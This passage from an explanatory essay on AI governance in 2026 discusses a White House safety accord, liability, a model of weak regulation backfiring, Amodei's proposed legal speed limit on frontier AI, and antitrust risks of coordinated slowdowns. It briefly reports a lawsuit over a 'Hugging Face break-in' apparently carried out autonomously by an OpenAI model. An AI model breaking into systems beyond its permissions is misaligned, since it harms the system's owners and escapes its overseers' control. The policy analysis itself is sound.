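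Seventeen days after Amodei's essay on pacing, President Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives it the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which supplies chips to the other five. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four steps:

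1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalty for a company that does none of this. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

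The signatories and the administration seemed to differ about what came next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord's text allows its steps to become law later. But Trump promised the same day that he would never stifle the technology, which weakened any threat of regulation that might have encouraged compliance. Nuclear operators, by contrast, policed themselves successfully with the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

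By early December the accord had produced deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Anthropic had already agreed in October to independent assessment by METR.

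A deadline can mildly penalize companies that lag. If five companies have auditors on January 1 and the sixth does not, reporters will ask why. That kind of pressure got most of the Seoul signatories to publish frameworks, but it did little to make the frameworks strict. Similarly, an auditor can satisfy the accord without telling a company to stop. Illinois had also enacted its audit requirement two months before the signing, so the companies were partly promising to do early what the law would soon require.

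Civil liability may have more influence than the accord. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the harm. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer fraud law and argue that the model's autonomy is no excuse. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

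Liability works like a fine that grows with the harm and applies regardless of what a developer's rivals do. If carelessness adds a 1% chance of $20 billion in damage, that carelessness costs a liable developer $200 million on average, which is 200 times California's maximum fine for one violation. But liability depends on the developer being able to pay and on victims being able to show that the developer caused the harm. Neither is likely for the worst disasters, so liability gives developers a stronger reason to prevent break-ins than to prevent a catastrophe.

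### When weak safety rules lower safety

A law that sets a safety standard can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer first brings the system to safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. The two share revenue that depends on the final level. In the simplest version, revenue is rβ₁ and the developer's share is δ. The developer spends c₀β₀² on safety and the specialist spends c₁(β₁ − β₀)², so each extra unit of safety is more expensive than the last.

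Suppose that r is 2, both cost factors are 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 to the system's safety, for a final level of 1, and each makes a profit of 0.75. If a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.8, the final level drops from 1 to 0.8. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 even without help, so it stops investing in safety and makes a profit of 0.8. The specialist has to provide all the safety itself and makes a profit of only 0.16.

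| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must contribute 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| Developer must contribute 1, specialist must reach 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last rule makes the product twice as safe as it was without regulation, and both companies earn more. Without regulation, they were in a social dilemma in which each invested too little because the other received half of the resulting revenue. A standard that binds both resolves the dilemma because each can invest more knowing that the other will too.

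Laufer and colleagues find that backfiring is common in their model. It can occur whenever, without regulation, the developer would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit. Rules help everyone only if regulators set suitable standards for both companies. In the example above, a developer would prefer a weak rule for specialists to a rule for itself. That preference may be relevant when a developer argues that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the models themselves.

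The state laws apply to frontier developers, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires in this model. They also set no minimum level of safety. The result that regulation can help everybody depends on customers paying more for a safer product, and they are more likely to pay more for reliability than for restraint. The model also leaves out competition between developers. It therefore shows how companies working on the same product could both benefit from a rule, which is an easier problem than getting rivals to slow down.

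### Amodei's legal speed limit

In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory federal testing. He wanted the tests to cover the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, an ancient tree-like creature who takes a full day to say hello.

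His November proposal goes further. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes its five principles:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed private testers would examine models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
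- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- A model that passed a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching progress in safety and security.

The first three principles would mostly let outsiders see what developers are doing, although testers could also stop a model. The last two would limit speed directly. A mandatory wait removes a developer's gain from skipping it if the penalty is large enough and somebody can detect a breach. The evaluators inside each company would probably have to detect breaches, since rivals cannot see how a company uses its unreleased models.

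Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for the law. The difference roughly indicates how much Anthropic thinks it would lose by waiting alone. It fits a stag hunt, in which the company would wait longer if it knew that the others would, and it fits a social dilemma equally well, because a company in one would also prefer a law that binds everyone.

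The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary period is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines a car going 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had previously described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once AI is improving itself, it needs six more generations to reach the most dangerous levels. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of the proposed legal waits would add 360 to 540, about the extra year or more that Amodei hopes to gain. Even this is an upper limit, because a company could keep doing research with its previous model while it waited.

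Other critics object to who is making the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and that regulation can change them. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A speed limit imposed now might keep Anthropic in front. This is a stronger objection to letting Anthropic write the rules than to having rules, because a legally required wait would also bind the leader, which usually has the best new model to put to use.

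Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law replaces state laws. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says compliance should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and would let federal law override the states on matters such as deepfakes but not on frontier safety. In 2025 Congress tried to block state AI laws without replacing them. A federal law that replaced the state fines with weak ones could make restraint less attractive than it is now. By late September Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed new rules, though Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to shift.

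### The antitrust suit

On September 18, 2026, six days after the heads of the leading developers endorsed pacing, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under antitrust law. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers.

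The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Four companies that slow down separately have not broken it, even if they do so in the same week. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove an agreement. Public statements in favor of going slower are weak evidence of one, especially since the companies kept releasing models that autumn.

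Courts can infer an agreement from behavior, however, and one sign they look for is a company doing something that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same. Restraint fits that description in both a stag hunt and a social dilemma. OpenAI's pauses in August and September are easy to defend because the company had security failures to repair regardless of what its rivals did. A developer that slowed down only after hearing that the others would too is in a weaker legal position, even though it is behaving as it should in a stag hunt.

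Even a public offer to coordinate can carry antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. An AI developer's statement that it would slow down if others verifiably did the same has a similar structure, although its purpose is very different and people need not interpret it as an offer about prices.

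The possible antitrust damages are far larger than the fines in the state safety laws, because successful private plaintiffs can recover three times what they lost. If 50 million subscribers each showed that an illegal slowdown had cost them $3, triple damages would come to $450 million. A developer considering a joint pause might therefore have more to fear from lawsuits by customers who want faster progress than from state enforcement of its safety promises.

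### The request for an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration suspected the companies of trying to protect their position from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) also dismissed the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

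Most specialists who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, America's largest business lobby, thought safety cooperation did not need a special antitrust exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously, and their opinions have no legal force. Several thought courts could already handle legitimate safety cooperation under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. One suggested using a standard-setting organization. The most common answer was that guidance would help, even without an exemption. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can issue advisory opinions.

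An agreement to slow down is harder to defend than a shared safety test. One respondent worried that weighing lost competition against safety would count a benefit unrelated to competition, which a 1978 Supreme Court decision may forbid. In that case, the National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed to slow down would be making much the same argument as the engineers. An agreement to delay better products restricts competition on quality, even if developers say they still compete on price and quality.

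Another respondent warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards under the cover of safety. Another thought the developers had already shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public, and concluded that government should regulate AI in advance.

### Why a profitable slowdown looks like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit what they sell or to raise prices. Its members have the same problem as developers trying to slow down together, since each can gain by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Anything that makes a slowdown more profitable for the developers can help it last, but that profit may come at customers' expense.

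Suppose two developers agree to hold back. Each gets 9 per round if both do so, 7 if both race, and 10 if it races while its rival holds back. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later round if its rival then races forever. Each will therefore keep to the agreement if it thinks that, after each round, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another.

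Now suppose weaker competition lets a developer charge its customers more, which adds 2 to its payoff whenever its rival holds back. A developer that breaks the agreement still gains 1, but it now loses 4 in every later round, so a one-in-five chance of another round is enough to keep it from breaking the agreement. The higher prices make the slowdown more stable but no safer. A judge who sees two companies willingly keeping to it cannot tell from their behavior whether they fear a disaster or enjoy the higher prices, and both may well be true.

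A slowdown agreed among the leaders could also protect them from newcomers. An agreement that limits only its members gives outsiders time to catch up, but it may keep them out if the members persuade a government to extend it to everyone, with tests that only large companies can afford. Amodei's proposal would exempt companies well behind the frontier, which reduces this danger until one of them gets close.

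Embedded evaluators raise a similar problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are better able to pace together when they can see each other's progress quickly. Members of a cartel also need to know quickly when another member cheats, and antitrust authorities are suspicious of competitors that exchange detailed information about their plans. An evaluator could reduce this suspicion by reporting to a government agency, or by publishing only whether a company had passed an agreed threshold. It would still have to report quickly enough for the other companies to respond.

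A slowdown agreement would look less like a cartel if the companies left prices and customers out of it, opened its standards to newcomers, set an end date and showed that they had moved staff from improving capabilities to safety work. Anthropic says it is moving more than a hundred technical staff in this way, according to Parekh. These steps would not guarantee that a court would approve the agreement.

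Asking for a law is safer because American antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation, even if the legislation would reduce competition. If Congress then required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, none would need an agreement with its rivals to do so. The ozone treaty's trade ban also depended on governments. Developers that want to slow down together therefore have a legal as well as a strategic reason to go to Congress. Their critics have good reason to read the bill closely, since it could also reduce competition.
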